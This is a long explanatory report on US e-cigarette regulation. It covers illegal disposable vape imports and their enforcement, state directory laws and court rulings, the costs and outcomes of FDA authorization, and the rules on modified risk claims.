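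Among middle and high school students who vaped in 2025, 66.3% usually used disposables, 12.0% used pods or cartridges, and 5.4% used tanks or similar refillable devices, according to survey results in the FDA's May 2026 enforcement guidance. Another 16.4% were not sure what type they had.

Brands change quickly. Puff Bar was students' favorite in 2022, but Elf Bar had become the best-selling disposable in tracked stores by that December, according to Roll Call's *Disposable vape sales soared after FDA focused efforts elsewhere* (2023). Elf Bar was also the most popular e-cigarette among teenagers in 2023, as Perrone reported in *FDA and DOJ pledge more cooperation on illegal e-cigarettes*. By early 2026, the leading disposables in tracked stores included Geek Bar Pulse and Breeze Smoke, but store sales do not show how many buyers were young.

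The FDA's 2020 enforcement priorities, which singled out flavored cartridges, helped disposables take over. The CDC Foundation's *New Study Highlights Increased Sales of E-Cigarettes in Flavors Appealing to Youth* gives the change in unit sales between early 2020 and December 2022:

| | Early 2020 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridges, share of all e-cigarettes | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Disposables, share of all e-cigarettes | 24.7% | 51.8% |
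| Tobacco and menthol, share of cartridges | 74.2% | 99.5% |
| Tobacco and menthol, share of disposables | 19.5% | 7.9% |

Cartridge companies largely did what the FDA wanted, and fruit and candy flavors nearly disappeared from cartridges. But total sales rose by 46.6% over the period, according to KERO, a California television station. That means cartridge sales fell by only about 6% while disposable sales roughly tripled. Some vapers no doubt switched from cartridges to disposables, but most of the growth in disposables was additional sales. The policy was probably not the only cause, since JUUL had already withdrawn its sweet flavors in 2019, leaving customers looking for a replacement.

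### From the factory to the shop

Most disposables come from factories in China. Guangdong Qisitech, for example, makes Geek Bar. The FDA has named Geek Bar and Foger among the brands that are illegal to import, so declaring a shipment honestly would give customs inspectors a reason to stop it.

Many importers disguise their shipments. In a 2025 operation in Chicago, inspectors found many shipments with vague or misleading descriptions and incorrect values, according to an FDA statement quoted by NACS, the convenience-store trade association. Officials thought the importers were trying to avoid both customs duties and safety checks. A 2026 press release from US Customs and Border Protection, *Operation Red Mist*, described sea cargo that importers had misclassified and mislabeled.

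Once shipments clear the port, distributors supply thousands of vape shops, gas stations and convenience stores. Many of these shops get most of their revenue from illegal products. The head of one North Carolina chain told a court that 58% of its 2024 revenue came from vapes that the state was about to prohibit.

Manufacturers can also rename their products. According to KERO, Elf Bar has sold the same line under the name EBDESIGN. Warning letters and import alerts identify products by name, so a new name gives the seller some time before officials catch up, though the company may have had other reasons for the change. Other Chinese firms have started to label products "made in the USA".

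Some Chinese brands now seem to be making vapes in the United States. On October 30, 2026, officers raided a warehouse complex in Chino, California, and found about 850,000 vapes and components, along with machinery for branding and wrapping them. A person involved in the investigation told Reuters it was the first evidence that major Chinese brands had moved some production to the country. The site seems to have held both genuine and counterfeit goods. Reuters scanned a code on a Geek Bar box in a photograph of the raid and verified on the brand's website that the product was authentic.

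### What have federal agencies done?

The FDA's most common tool is the warning letter. By 2025 it had sent more than 750 to companies that made, sold or distributed unauthorized tobacco products, according to the FDA. In June 2023 alone it warned 189 retailers, many of them over Elf Bar and Esco Bars. The agency has also written to importers, demanding that they provide information about suspicious shipments within 30 days. A warning letter carries no penalty unless the agency follows it up, and sellers know that the FDA cannot take them all to court.

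The FDA usually needs the Department of Justice to get an injunction or seize goods from a warehouse. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 88 enforcement actions by the department from fiscal 2022 through 2025. Fifty only added a company to a list of online and mail-order sellers that had broken the rules on taxes, shipping or age checks. HealthDay puts the number of injunction cases at 20. The other 18 actions included civil fines, forfeitures and one criminal prosecution. The yearly total jumped to 60 in fiscal 2025, mainly because the department added more names to the list. Xu saw this approach as a poor fit for a market where most illegal products are sold over the counter.

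In June 2024 the FDA and the Justice Department set up a task force to share information and coordinate cases. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the US Marshals, the Postal Inspection Service, the Federal Trade Commission and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) among the task force's members. Eight months later the Attorney General told ATF to move resources from alcohol and tobacco to other priorities. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had not needed to assess their resources for e-cigarette enforcement because they handled so few cases. The low number of cases is poor evidence that the department has enough staff, because a department short of staff would also bring few cases.

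Agencies have had more visible results at the border. In September 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced the seizure of 4.7 million e-cigarettes in Chicago, which it called the largest ever (HHS, 2025). The following spring, agents in Operation Red Mist seized nearly four times as many in a few weeks (Tobacco Reporter, *CBP Seizes $175M in Illicit Vapes from Maritime Cargo*, 2026).

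| Operation | Units | Stated value | Time tracked stores take to sell as many disposables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint seizure, October 2024 | 3 million | $76 million | 9 days |
| Chicago, September 2025 | 4.7 million | $86.5 million | 13 days |
| Distributors and shops in seven states, September 2025 | More than 2 million | Not given | 6 days |
| Operation Red Mist, spring 2026 | More than 18 million | More than $175 million | 7 weeks |
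| Chino factory, October 2026 | 850,000 | Not given | 2 days |

The last column uses the March 2026 rate of 10.6 million disposables a month. Units are a better basis for comparison than dollars because the agencies valued the goods at about $25 each in 2024 and less than $10 each in Operation Red Mist.

At that rate, tracked stores sell about 127 million disposables a year. If the government repeated Operation Red Mist every year and seized nothing else, importers would need to ship 145 million to keep those stores supplied, and would lose about one in eight. That is a real expense, but importers could absorb it or pass it on to customers. The loss would be a smaller share of the whole trade, because many disposables go to shops the scanners do not cover.

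Enforcement has sometimes reduced supply. Seizures, state action and steep tariffs limited imports in early 2025, but imports later recovered, according to FDA data. Altria and British American Tobacco said in 2026 that tougher enforcement was affecting the market, and British American Tobacco attributed higher sales to it.

Officials have also looked for ways to stop illegal vapes before they leave China. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule to help it identify illegal products from foreign manufacturers. That September, Republican senators urged Donald Trump to raise the issue of illegal vapes with Xi Jinping ahead of the two presidents' summit, according to Rowe (2026) in *Senate Republicans urge Trump to press Xi over illicit Chinese vapes*.

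### State directories

Several states have stopped waiting for federal agencies to act. Fifteen had passed directory laws by September 2025, according to Haynes and Jordan (2025), in *28 State AGs Defend State ENDS Directory Laws in Amicus Brief*. These laws let shops sell only the e-cigarettes on a state list, so an inspector does not have to investigate a product's history with the FDA.

North Carolina lists an unauthorized product only if it was on the market by August 8, 2016, and its maker met the 2020 application deadline. Superficial changes, such as a new name or package, are allowed. The manufacturer must certify each year that its product qualifies and pay $2,000 at first, then $500 a year. The state can fine a shop for selling an unlisted product and seize the goods. The law also treats such a sale as a deceptive trade practice, so competitors can sue.

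Vape companies argue that these laws interfere with the FDA's work. Under federal law, only the United States may enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and states may not set their own premarket review requirements for tobacco products, but they keep the power to restrict tobacco sales. The Fourth Circuit relied on that power when it declined to block North Carolina's law on July 30, 2026, in *Vapor Technology Association v. Wooten* (posted by FindLaw). The court reasoned that the state was not enforcing federal law, because an official has to prove only that a shop sold an unlisted product, not that the product lacked an FDA order.

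The Eighth Circuit ruled for Iowa on the same day, and the Seventh Circuit had ruled for Wisconsin in April. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Appellate Vape Rulings May Expand State Regulation Powers* (2026) notes that these were early rulings on whether to block the laws while the lawsuits continued. The law firm also thinks the courts avoided a harder question. If Congress wanted only the FDA to enforce premarket review, a state that bases its list on FDA decisions may be doing part of the FDA's job. The objection has some force, but accepting it would leave the states unable to stop sales that federal law already forbids.

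Pennsylvania won a fuller victory on October 14, 2026, when Judge Julia Munley decided the claim that federal law overrides the state's directory, granting the state summary judgment. On October 28 she refused to suspend the law while the companies appealed to the Third Circuit, according to Tobacco Reporter. In Virginia, a judge blocked parts of the state's law in December 2025, but the Fourth Circuit let enforcement go ahead two months later, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Vape Groups Challenge Va. Restrictions, Allege Tobacco Lobbying* (2026).

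Pennsylvania and the federal government now tolerate different unauthorized e-cigarettes. Pennsylvania lists such a product only if its maker applied for FDA authorization by September 9, 2020, according to National Law Review's *Pennsylvania's New ENDS Directory Law Raises the Bar for Market Access* (2026). Because the FDA's May 2026 policy covers only newer applications, an unauthorized product can qualify under both policies only if its maker has applied more than once.

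Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how a directory affects sales. Tobacco Reporter's *Vaping Industry Battles North Carolina E-Cig Ban* (2025) reported that North Carolina's law had already removed Elf Bar and Geek Bar from store shelves, but not how many people bought them elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from California's ban on flavored products, which is a different kind of law. According to the *State E-Cigarette Sales Data Brief*, sales of flavors other than tobacco, including menthol, fell 73.2% in the state's tracked stores, from 624,000 units to 167,000. Tobacco-flavored sales rose 21.5%, which offset only about a tenth of the drop. The remaining customers may have quit, gone back to cigarettes, or bought from vape shops, websites or neighboring states. Sales of "clear" products also rose more than sixfold. Their sellers call them unflavored, but many probably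 contain cooling chemicals.

### Too little enforcement, or too few lawful products?

Tobacco companies and health groups mostly blame weak enforcement. The federal record supports this view, and the Eighth Circuit also attributed the wide availability of unauthorized products to the FDA's policy of deferring action and deciding case by case. If enforcement matters, tougher action should push some customers toward lawful products, and British American Tobacco's higher sales suggest that it did. California's experience also shows that a point-of-sale rule can remove most prohibited products from ordinary stores, even if people can still buy them elsewhere.

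Vape shops blame the shortage of lawful products. In CBS News' *Pennsylvania vape shops face major changes as new registry law takes effect*, a shop owner said that 95% of her vape stock was about to become illegal and that most of her customers were trying to give up cigarettes. An Iowa shop owner told NBC Palm Springs, in *Federal Court Clears Way for Iowa Vape Registry Law Enforcement* (2026), that nearly all of the state's vape shops would close if they could sell only six products. Both owners have a business to protect, and although their claims about stock are plausible, those claims don't establish how many customers would buy lawful products if shops sold nothing else.

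The scanner data allow a better test, because the FDA has authorized many products in some flavors and none in others.

| Flavor | Share of all e-cigarette sales, December 2025 | Authorized share within that flavor |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 20.8% | 93.1% |
| Menthol | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| All others | 38.8% | 0% |

Federal enforcement was weak for all three groups, yet lawful products had almost the whole tobacco-flavored market. This fits the vape shops' explanation that few people buy an illegal product when they can buy an authorized one in the flavor they want. The comparison is not conclusive, because makers of illegal disposables may see little profit in tobacco flavor. Authorization may also achieve less than the tobacco-flavored market suggests. NJOY and JUUL both had lawful menthol products by then, but almost three-quarters of menthol sales were still unauthorized, probably in large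 part because Vuse's menthol cartridges stayed on sale.

Allowing more flavors would not remove demand from teenagers, whom retailers cannot legally supply. They might still buy illegal disposables or get lawful flavored products from older friends. The FDA has kept most flavors off the lawful market to protect young people, but that works only if the agency can also keep illegal versions out of shops.

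Both explanations are partly right. Many customers want products the FDA has not authorized because lawful flavors are scarce, and they can buy them at a gas station because enforcement is weak. Seizures alone have not stopped the sales, because demand remains and importers can replace what they lose. Authorizing more flavors would attract adults who prefer a lawful product, but a manufacturer that had paid for years of studies would still compete with companies that had paid for none. Sales of Glas's fruit pods, authorized in May 2026, could begin to show how many adults would switch to a lawful flavor. But the pods also require an app and an ID check, so poor sales would not prove that smokers do not want lawful fruit flavors.

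## Which companies obtained authorization, and at what cost?

More than 500 companies had products under FDA review after the 2020 deadline. By late August 2026, only five companies had obtained authorization for any e-cigarette. The table includes the 45 products on the FDA (2026) list, last updated in May, and the three JUUL2 products authorized in August.

| Brand | Company | Owner | Year of order | Products |
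|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuse Solo | R.J. Reynolds Vapor | British American Tobacco | 2021 | 3 |
| Vuse Vibe and Ciro | R.J. Reynolds Vapor | British American Tobacco | 2022 | 6 |
| Vuse Alto | R.J. Reynolds Vapor | British American Tobacco | 2024 | 7 |
| Logic Pro, Power and Vapeleaf | Logic | Japan Tobacco | 2022 | 8 |
| NJOY Ace | NJOY | Altria | 2022 (4) and 2024 (2) | 6 |
| NJOY Daily | NJOY | Altria | 2022 (2) and 2024 (2) | 4 |
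| JUUL | JUUL Labs | Independent | 2025 | 5 |
| Glas G2 | Glas | Independent | 2026 | 6 |
| JUUL2 | JUUL Labs | Independent | 2026 | 3 |

Cigarette companies own the makers of 34 of these 48 products, or 71%. Before JUUL2 the figure was 76%.

Part of that share came from an acquisition. Altria agreed to buy NJOY in March 2023 for $2.75 billion, according to Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes*. By then the FDA had authorized six of NJOY's ten products and was reviewing the other four. If we count only products whose maker already belonged to a cigarette company when it applied, the total falls to 24, exactly half. (JUUL is a partial exception, since Altria held a 35% stake when JUUL applied in 2020 and gave it up in 2023.)

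Reynolds and Logic have FDA authorization only for tobacco-flavored products. All nine authorized menthol products and both authorized fruit-flavored products came from NJOY, JUUL and Glas, which started outside the cigarette industry.

The list also makes the choice look wider than it is. Jim McDonald pointed out in Vaping360's *Updated List of FDA-Authorized Vapes* (2023, since updated) that the FDA counts devices and refills separately and includes near-identical versions of the same device. Reynolds has stopped selling the Vuse Ciro, and Logic's Vapeleaf heats capsules of tobacco instead of liquid. By McDonald's count, customers could buy ten authorized devices in May 2026, eight of them from companies owned by cigarette makers.

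### A short list in a crowded market

A company's share of authorized products is a poor guide to its share of sales. In December 2025, authorized products accounted for only 30.6% of e-cigarette spending in stores with scanner data, and part of that went to JUUL. The three cigarette companies' authorized products therefore had less than a third of that market, although they made up most of the products the FDA had authorized.

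Their total share was probably larger, because Reynolds was also selling menthol Vuse cartridges that the FDA had refused to authorize. Unauthorized cartridges of all brands made up somewhat more than a quarter of spending. Even if all of these had been Vuse cartridges and cigarette companies had made every authorized sale, the three groups together would have had less than 60% of sales, not counting disposables.

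Five manufacturers sell e-cigarettes legally, but ordinary gas stations also carry many brands of unauthorized disposables. The legal market is therefore much more concentrated than the market as a whole, and anyone who judges competition from the FDA's list will overstate the five companies' power over prices.

### What does an application cost?

Published estimates of what an application costs differ widely. Enorama Pharma, a small maker of nicotine pouches, sued the FDA over this cost in February 2026. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Enorama Sues FDA for Disparate Pouch PMTAs* (2026), Enorama said in its complaint that the FDA had estimated $181,686 to $2 million for a bundled application, which covers several products in one submission. Enorama put the real cost at $3 million to more than $15 million.

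The company blames the FDA, which it says once suggested that applicants could rely on publicly available data but now requires scientific studies of the specific product. Enorama has an interest in a high figure, and it sells pouches, which, unlike e-cigarettes, need no battery or aerosol tests. Neither range is an audited account of what a successful e-cigarette application cost.

A gap this wide is still plausible, because the cost depends heavily on the size of the effect the company has to prove. Suppose a switching trial costs $2,000 per smoker, an invented figure. A trial looking for an eight-point difference between two flavors would need about 680 people and cost $1.4 million. One looking for a three-point difference would need about 4,400 and cost $8.8 million. Without a threshold from the FDA, a company can't tell in advance how much to budget.

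Waiting for a decision adds to the cost. At the end of 2025, nearly 132,000 applications had been pending for an average of 1,266 days, according to an audit described in Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026). If a company's capital costs 10% a year, $3 million spent on an application grows to about $4.2 million over that wait.

### Why many small products cost more than one big one

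Most of these costs do not depend on how much a product sells. A laboratory charges the same to test a liquid that sells 2,000 bottles a year as it does to test one that sells two million. A company that sells many liquids also has to repeat many of the tests for each flavor and strength.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies each spend $3 million on shared work, such as a switching study, and $50,000 on tests for each product. They spread the cost over five years of sales.

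| | Pod company | Liquid company |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 6 | 100 |
| Units sold per year | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Cost of the application | $3.3 million | $8 million |
| Cost per unit | 7 cents | $8 |

The liquid company could apply for only its ten best products, which would cut the cost to $3.5 million. But if each liquid sells 2,000 bottles a year and the customers for the other ninety go elsewhere, the cost per bottle rises to $35. Dropping products helps only if most customers accept one of the remaining flavors, and people often buy bottled liquids for the variety.

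A liquid company can save some money by reusing test results or citing a supplier's file, but it must still show a benefit to smokers. The list of authorized products is consistent with these costs. Vuse Alto has two tobacco flavors in three strengths, and JUUL applied for two flavors in two strengths. The FDA has not authorized any bottled liquid for refillable devices, which were the main business of the small manufacturers.

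### The price of a place in the queue

In April 2025, R.J. Reynolds Vapor bought 12 products in the PACHA synthetic-nicotine line from Charlie's Holdings, along with their pending FDA applications. Charlie's had filed the applications in 2022. The price was $5 million in cash and up to $4.2 million more under certain conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa Vaping Company Sells Product Line for $9.2 Million* (2025).

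Charlie's Holdings (2025) reported that the same buyer paid $1 million for a single product that August, bringing the total to 16 products and $7.5 million in cash. Three others must have sold for about $1.5 million between the first deal and the August sale. The cash price per product rose from roughly $417,000 in the first deal to $500,000 and then to $1 million, though the last product may have been a better one.

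Charlie's made $6.5 million from selling applications and $2.5 million from everything else in the second quarter of 2025, according to Charlie's Holdings (2025), though a year later the company revised the $2.5 million to $1.8 million. Its 2025 profit was $4.5 million, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Charlie’s Holdings Reports 169% Revenue Increase*. Without the $7.5 million, it would probably have made a loss.

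Reynolds has its own scientists and could have written new applications, but buying saved it about three years of waiting. The price covered the products as well as their place in the queue. Those products were not authorized, though, and Reynolds could have developed similar liquids, so a good part of the money must have paid for the filing date and the chance of approval.

The FDA's May 2026 enforcement policy has probably raised the value of a pending application. According to Charlie's Holdings (2026), the agency told the company on June 23 that it had tentatively chosen 30 PACHA items for its public list. The company called this "highly favorable".

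An authorized product is worth far more than one still under review. Vaping360 reports that Altria promised NJOY's owners another $250 million if the FDA authorized one product, the Ace menthol pod with 5% nicotine. The FDA authorized it in June 2024. Even if the application had cost $15 million, Enorama's highest figure, the promised payment would have been more than sixteen times that amount.

### The small companies' lawsuits

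Small manufacturers have challenged the FDA's 2021 rule on applications under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires an agency to analyze how a new rule would affect small businesses unless it certifies that the rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of them. The FDA certified this in 2021, relying on its economic analysis for the 2016 deeming rule.

Seven small makers of e-liquids and a trade association challenged the certification in *Kealani Distribution v. FDA*. The judges seemed receptive at the hearing, where they pressed the FDA on how it had moved from a more flexible approach in 2016 to a more demanding one in 2021, according to Tobacco Reporter's *5th Circ. Grills FDA on PMTA Rules*. But the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for the agency on February 26, 2026. According to Tobacco Reporter, the court held that the 2016 analysis gave the FDA enough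 facts to certify the rule. It also held that the Tobacco Control Act itself imposes the main duties, such as reporting everything known about a product's health risks, and that the FDA cannot waive them.

A federal judge in Florida reached the opposite preliminary view a few months later. Zest Brands, which makes synthetic-nicotine pouches called ZEO Universe, had applied in May 2022, and the FDA had refused to file its applications. The judge suspended that refusal until the case ends. Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Court Finds FDA Likely Failed to Assess Economic Impact* (2026) reports that the court called the small-business certification "facially false". Zest Brands (2026) says it can keep selling its pouches, which more than 10,000 shops carry, while the case continues. *FDA Appeals Order Keeping Synthetic Nicotine Pouches On The Market* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the government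 had filed a notice of appeal by June 11.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Fifth Circuit asked whether an analysis from 2016 was good enough for e-liquid makers, who were the center of attention that year. According to Zest, the Florida court faulted the FDA for not studying small makers of novel products like nicotine pouches, which were barely present in the American market at the time. The Florida ruling may therefore do little for e-cigarette companies even if it survives the appeal, and it is only a prediction of who will win.

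A final victory would not guarantee cheaper applications either. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to study the burden on small firms and consider alternatives, but not to choose the cheapest one, so the FDA could publish a better analysis and keep the same requirements.

Large companies oppose the rule too. *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* (Capriel, 2026) reports that Reynolds asked in September 2026 to join Altria's lawsuit against it. On September 28 the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to replace the rule, citing its own experience, the spread of an illicit market and the pace of new products. A new rule could cut paperwork and make the requirements clearer, but Congress would still require proof that each product protects public health, and producing that proof is likely to remain a large part of the cost.

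### Why did so few companies succeed?

The high cost of entry, the most obvious explanation, accounts well for the absence of bottled liquids and for the many small companies that submitted a survey when the FDA wanted a trial. It does not explain Glas, a small company that obtained six orders after a trial with only 400 smokers. It also does not explain Fontem, which makes the blu e-cigarettes and belongs to Imperial Brands, one of the world's largest cigarette companies, which could certainly have paid for the studies. The FDA's record of decisions shows denials for Fontem on five dates between April 2022 and August 2025, and no authorization.

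Another possibility is that the winners had better evidence. This is close to what the law is meant to reward, and it fits the failures of large companies as well as small ones. Reynolds could not obtain authorization for menthol versions of the Solo, Vibe, Ciro or Alto, and Logic's menthol products failed too, so the FDA evidently did not authorize everything cigarette companies submitted. But this explanation overlaps with the first, because good evidence costs money. A small company may have had a liquid that helped many smokers quit but lacked the money to prove it.

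Early sales may also have mattered. While the FDA tolerated unauthorized products, the leading brands earned the revenue to pay for research and had many customers to study, as JUUL did. But blu, the leading American brand in the early 2010s, has no authorization, and neither does Puff Bar. Glas obtained authorization without ever having been a major brand.

These cases suggest that only companies with enough money could apply seriously, and that their applications then passed or failed on the evidence. Early sales seem to have helped mainly by supplying the money. With only five successful companies, it is hard to be more precise. Acquisitions then concentrated the market further, and the nicotine pouch market is becoming concentrated too. The brands with authorized pouches include Altria's on!, Philip Morris International's ZYN and, since October 30, 2026, British American Tobacco's VELO,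 according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes 24 VELO Pouch Products* (2026).

The record is mixed on whether the cigarette companies wanted high barriers. Altria (2026) says in its complaint that it asked the FDA for less burdensome application formats in its 2019 comments on the proposed rule. Those formats would also have helped smaller competitors, though a company that expects to file many applications has its own reasons to want them shorter.

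### Were fewer makers the point?

Defenders of the system can reply that having a few accountable manufacturers is a good result. The FDA could not have properly inspected thousands of vape shops that mixed their own liquids, but it can monitor five companies. An authorized company also has more to lose, since the FDA can withdraw its authorization.

This is a reasonable defense of high standards, but a weaker one of high costs. The public health standard does not specify how many companies should make a product. Smokers lose out when a small manufacturer cannot afford a trial for a safe liquid, and that manufacturer's disappearance does not make Vuse or JUUL safer. Market concentration does not prove that regulation has failed, either. Smith argues in R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* (2026) that reform should be judged by whether adults find it easier to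 leave cigarettes without more young people and nonusers taking up nicotine, rather than by the number of authorized products.

The accountability argument also depends on unaccountable sellers leaving the market. Many small American companies filed applications, gave the FDA their names and addresses, and received denials. Importers of disposables who never applied are harder to find and have kept selling. For now, the system mostly burdens companies that the FDA can reach.

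## When may a company say its product is less harmful than cigarettes?

The FDA authorized Glas's pods partly because it estimated that they carry no more than 10% of a cigarette's cancer risk, but Glas may not print that estimate on the box. A marketing order lets a company sell a product but, according to National Law Review, does not let it claim reduced risk or reduced exposure. The company needs a second FDA decision, called a modified risk order, to make those claims.

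Under section 911 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified as *Modified risk tobacco products* (2024), a product needs an FDA order if its label or advertising suggests, even implicitly, that it is less harmful than another tobacco product, contains less of a substance or is free of it. An e-liquid labeled "no diacetyl" would need an order even if it contained none of that buttery flavoring chemical. So would a product labeled or advertised as "light", "mild" or "low", or one whose manufacturer made such claims to consumers in the media. Congress added this requirement because many smokers had wrongly believed that "light" cigarettes caused fewer health problems, which could weaken their motivation to quit.

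If a company claims that its product helps people quit smoking, drug law applies instead.

### Two kinds of order

A risk modification order allows a company to say that its product lowers the risk of disease. The company must show that the product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the whole population. This test is stricter than the public health standard that a product must meet to be sold. The FDA must also consider whether the product would attract people who would otherwise have quit tobacco, and how it compares with approved treatments such as nicotine patches.

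An exposure modification order allows only a narrower claim, that a product contains less of a harmful substance or exposes users to less of it. Congress meant it for products whose effect on disease would take long-term population studies to establish. The company must show that:

- the reduction in exposure is substantial, and users do not take in more of other harmful substances, apart from minimal increases;
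- later studies are reasonably likely to find a measurable and substantial fall in disease or death among users;
- consumers who see the claim will not be misled into thinking the product is, or has been shown to be, less harmful;
- the order is expected to benefit the population as a whole.

The second and third requirements are somewhat in tension, because a company has to persuade the FDA that its product will probably reduce disease and also show that its customers do not think this has been established.

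The FDA must publish each application, apart from trade secrets, and invite comments. It must also refer the application to its Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, which has 60 days to report its nonbinding recommendations.

In January 2026 the committee spent a day on the nicotine pouch ZYN without voting. Stanton Glantz argued in *FDA broke the law when it did not allow TPSAC to vote* (2026) that this violated section 911. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Positive After FDA's Zyn Hearing* reports that an executive of an online pouch retailer, who supported the application, also questioned the point of such meetings. The statute does not mention a vote, and the FDA says it considered the recommendations from the meeting. But Congress asked for the committee's recommendations, and those are hard to infer from its members' separate remarks.

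An exposure order lasts at most five years, while a risk order lasts for whatever period the FDA specifies. Under either order, the company must study how people use and understand the product once the claim is on the market, and report the results every year. The FDA must withdraw the order if the evidence no longer supports it.

### Which products have an order?

By mid-August 2026, FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* listed 36 products, counting each renewed product once, and none was an e-cigarette. The list includes only granted orders, so an e-cigarette application could be pending without appearing there.

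| Products | First order | Renewal | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Snus (8) | October 22, 2019 | November 7, 2024 | Lower risk of six diseases than from cigarettes |
| IQOS devices and tobacco sticks (5) | July 7, 2020; newer device March 11, 2022 | April 17, 2026 | Less exposure to harmful chemicals after switching completely |
| VLN cigarettes (2) | December 23, 2021 | Under review | Less nicotine |
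| Copenhagen Classic Snuff (1) | March 16, 2023 | None yet | Lower risk of lung cancer after switching completely |
| ZYN pouches (20) | June 30, 2026 | None yet | Lower risk of six diseases than from cigarettes |

General Snus is a Swedish tobacco that users place under the lip. The FDA allows the claim that using it instead of cigarettes "puts you at a lower risk of" mouth and lung cancer, heart disease, stroke, emphysema and chronic bronchitis, according to NACS's *FDA Renews Authorization for Eight General Snus Products*. Swedes have used snus long enough for researchers to compare users' actual rates of disease with smokers', which nobody can yet do for e-cigarettes.

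**ZYN**, which contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf, may carry the same claim, with its own name in place of General Snus. The orders cover ten varieties, including cinnamon and citrus, in two strengths. ZYN has no comparable long-term record, and the evidence came largely from the Swedish studies of snus. According to HCPLive (2026), the argument was that people use the two products in similar ways and absorb similar amounts of nicotine from them. Applying the snus findings to ZYN seems reasonable for lung disease, since neither product produces smoke, but members of the advisory committee were concerned about the lack of long-term data on pouches.

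**IQOS** is a device that heats sticks of tobacco. The FDA allows its maker, Philip Morris, to say that the system "heats tobacco but does not burn it" and that this greatly reduces the formation of harmful chemicals. According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Renews Modified Status for IQOS Products*, the claim ends by saying that switching completely from cigarettes to IQOS significantly reduces exposure to those chemicals, but it does not mention any disease.

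VLN is an ordinary burning cigarette with very little nicotine. FDA's *22nd Century Group Inc. Modified Risk Tobacco Product (MRTP) Applications* (2026) lists three permitted claims: "95% less nicotine", "Helps reduce your nicotine consumption" and "Greatly reduces your nicotine consumption". Each must appear with the words "Helps you smoke less". The FDA also recommended, but did not require, a statement that less nicotine "does NOT mean safer". 22nd Century cites research in which lower nicotine led people to smoke less and try to quit more often. The benefit depends on smokers changing their behavior, because the smoke from each cigarette is still dangerous. According to Tobacco Reporter, the company has nonetheless described VLN as authorized "to reduce the health harms of smoking", which goes further than the claims the FDA allowed.

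The FDA has tended to renew these orders late. It renewed General Snus's five-year orders 16 days after the five years were up. The first IQOS orders could legally last until July 2025 at most, and the FDA renewed them nine months later. VLN's orders expire in December 2026, but the advisory committee will not discuss their renewal until January 21, 2027, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Schedules Meeting for 22nd Century’s MRTP Renewals* (2026). 22nd Century had applied about a year before the expiry date. Section 911 has no provision for orders whose term ends during a review. The Administrative Procedure Act generally keeps a license in force while an agency considers a timely renewal request, and this rule may cover VLN's orders.

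VLN could also lose its claim if the FDA finalizes its January 2025 proposal to cut nicotine in cigarettes generally. "95% less nicotine" may then no longer distinguish VLN from its competitors, and section 911 requires the agency to withdraw an order if a new product standard makes the claim invalid.

### Nicopure and the right to advertise

E-cigarette companies argued that the First Amendment allowed them to make truthful statements about their products without first getting permission. Nicopure Labs, an e-liquid manufacturer, and an industry group sued in 2016. The trial court accepted that requiring permission restricted speech but upheld the rule because companies could still make a claim once they had proved it. In *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration* (December 2019), Judge Pillard affirmed that result for the D.C. Circuit on two grounds.

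She reasoned first that the FDA was using the companies' words only as evidence of what they were selling. A seller of saw palmetto extract may market it as a dietary supplement, but claiming on the label that it treats a disease makes it an unapproved drug. Similarly, an e-cigarette sold as less harmful is a modified risk product. Selling one without an order is illegal, and the First Amendment does not protect advertising for an illegal sale.

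For her second ground, Pillard assumed that the rule did burden speech. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, the government may restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Pillard found a substantial interest in keeping people from buying an addictive product with a false idea of its risks. She also noted that a literally true statement can mislead. A buyer may think an e-liquid free of one chemical is safer overall, even if it contains another that is just as harmful.

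The companies proposed two milder rules. One would let them make claims with a disclaimer, but Congress had found that consumers misread comparative tobacco advertisements even when the advertisements included explanations. The other would let the FDA inspect a company's evidence after the claim appeared. Pillard objected that the agency would have to keep testing products for an open-ended list of chemicals, even though the manufacturers knew best what their products contained.

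In *Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that *Nicopure* ruled out another challenge of the same kind. The Washington Legal Foundation had supported the companies, and its page *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2019) still describes the regulation as a restriction on truthful speech.

Pillard wrote that the Act keeps only misleading claims off the market, but this is open to question. A claim can be accurate and well understood and still fail if it would lead so many nonsmokers to use the product that the population as a whole would not benefit. The government would then be suppressing a true statement because of what people might do after hearing it, which is harder to defend under the First Amendment than suppressing a misleading one.

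The facts have also changed since 2019, when the FDA had not authorized any e-cigarette and Pillard could fairly call the industry's safety claims unsubstantiated. The agency later published its own estimate that JUUL's tobacco pods carry about 2% of the cancer risk of a reference cigarette. A company that wanted to quote that figure would have a stronger case than Nicopure did, but it would still need to show that buyers would not think the figure covered every kind of harm.

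### Do people understand the claims?

When the FDA renewed General Snus's orders, it found that consumers understood the claim and had an appropriate sense of the product's risk compared with cigarettes, NACS reported. FDA scientists reached a similar view of ZYN, saying consumer research suggested that the claim made people more aware of the lower risk without convincing them that the pouches were harmless. Seeing the claim did not make young adults more likely to say they intended to use ZYN.

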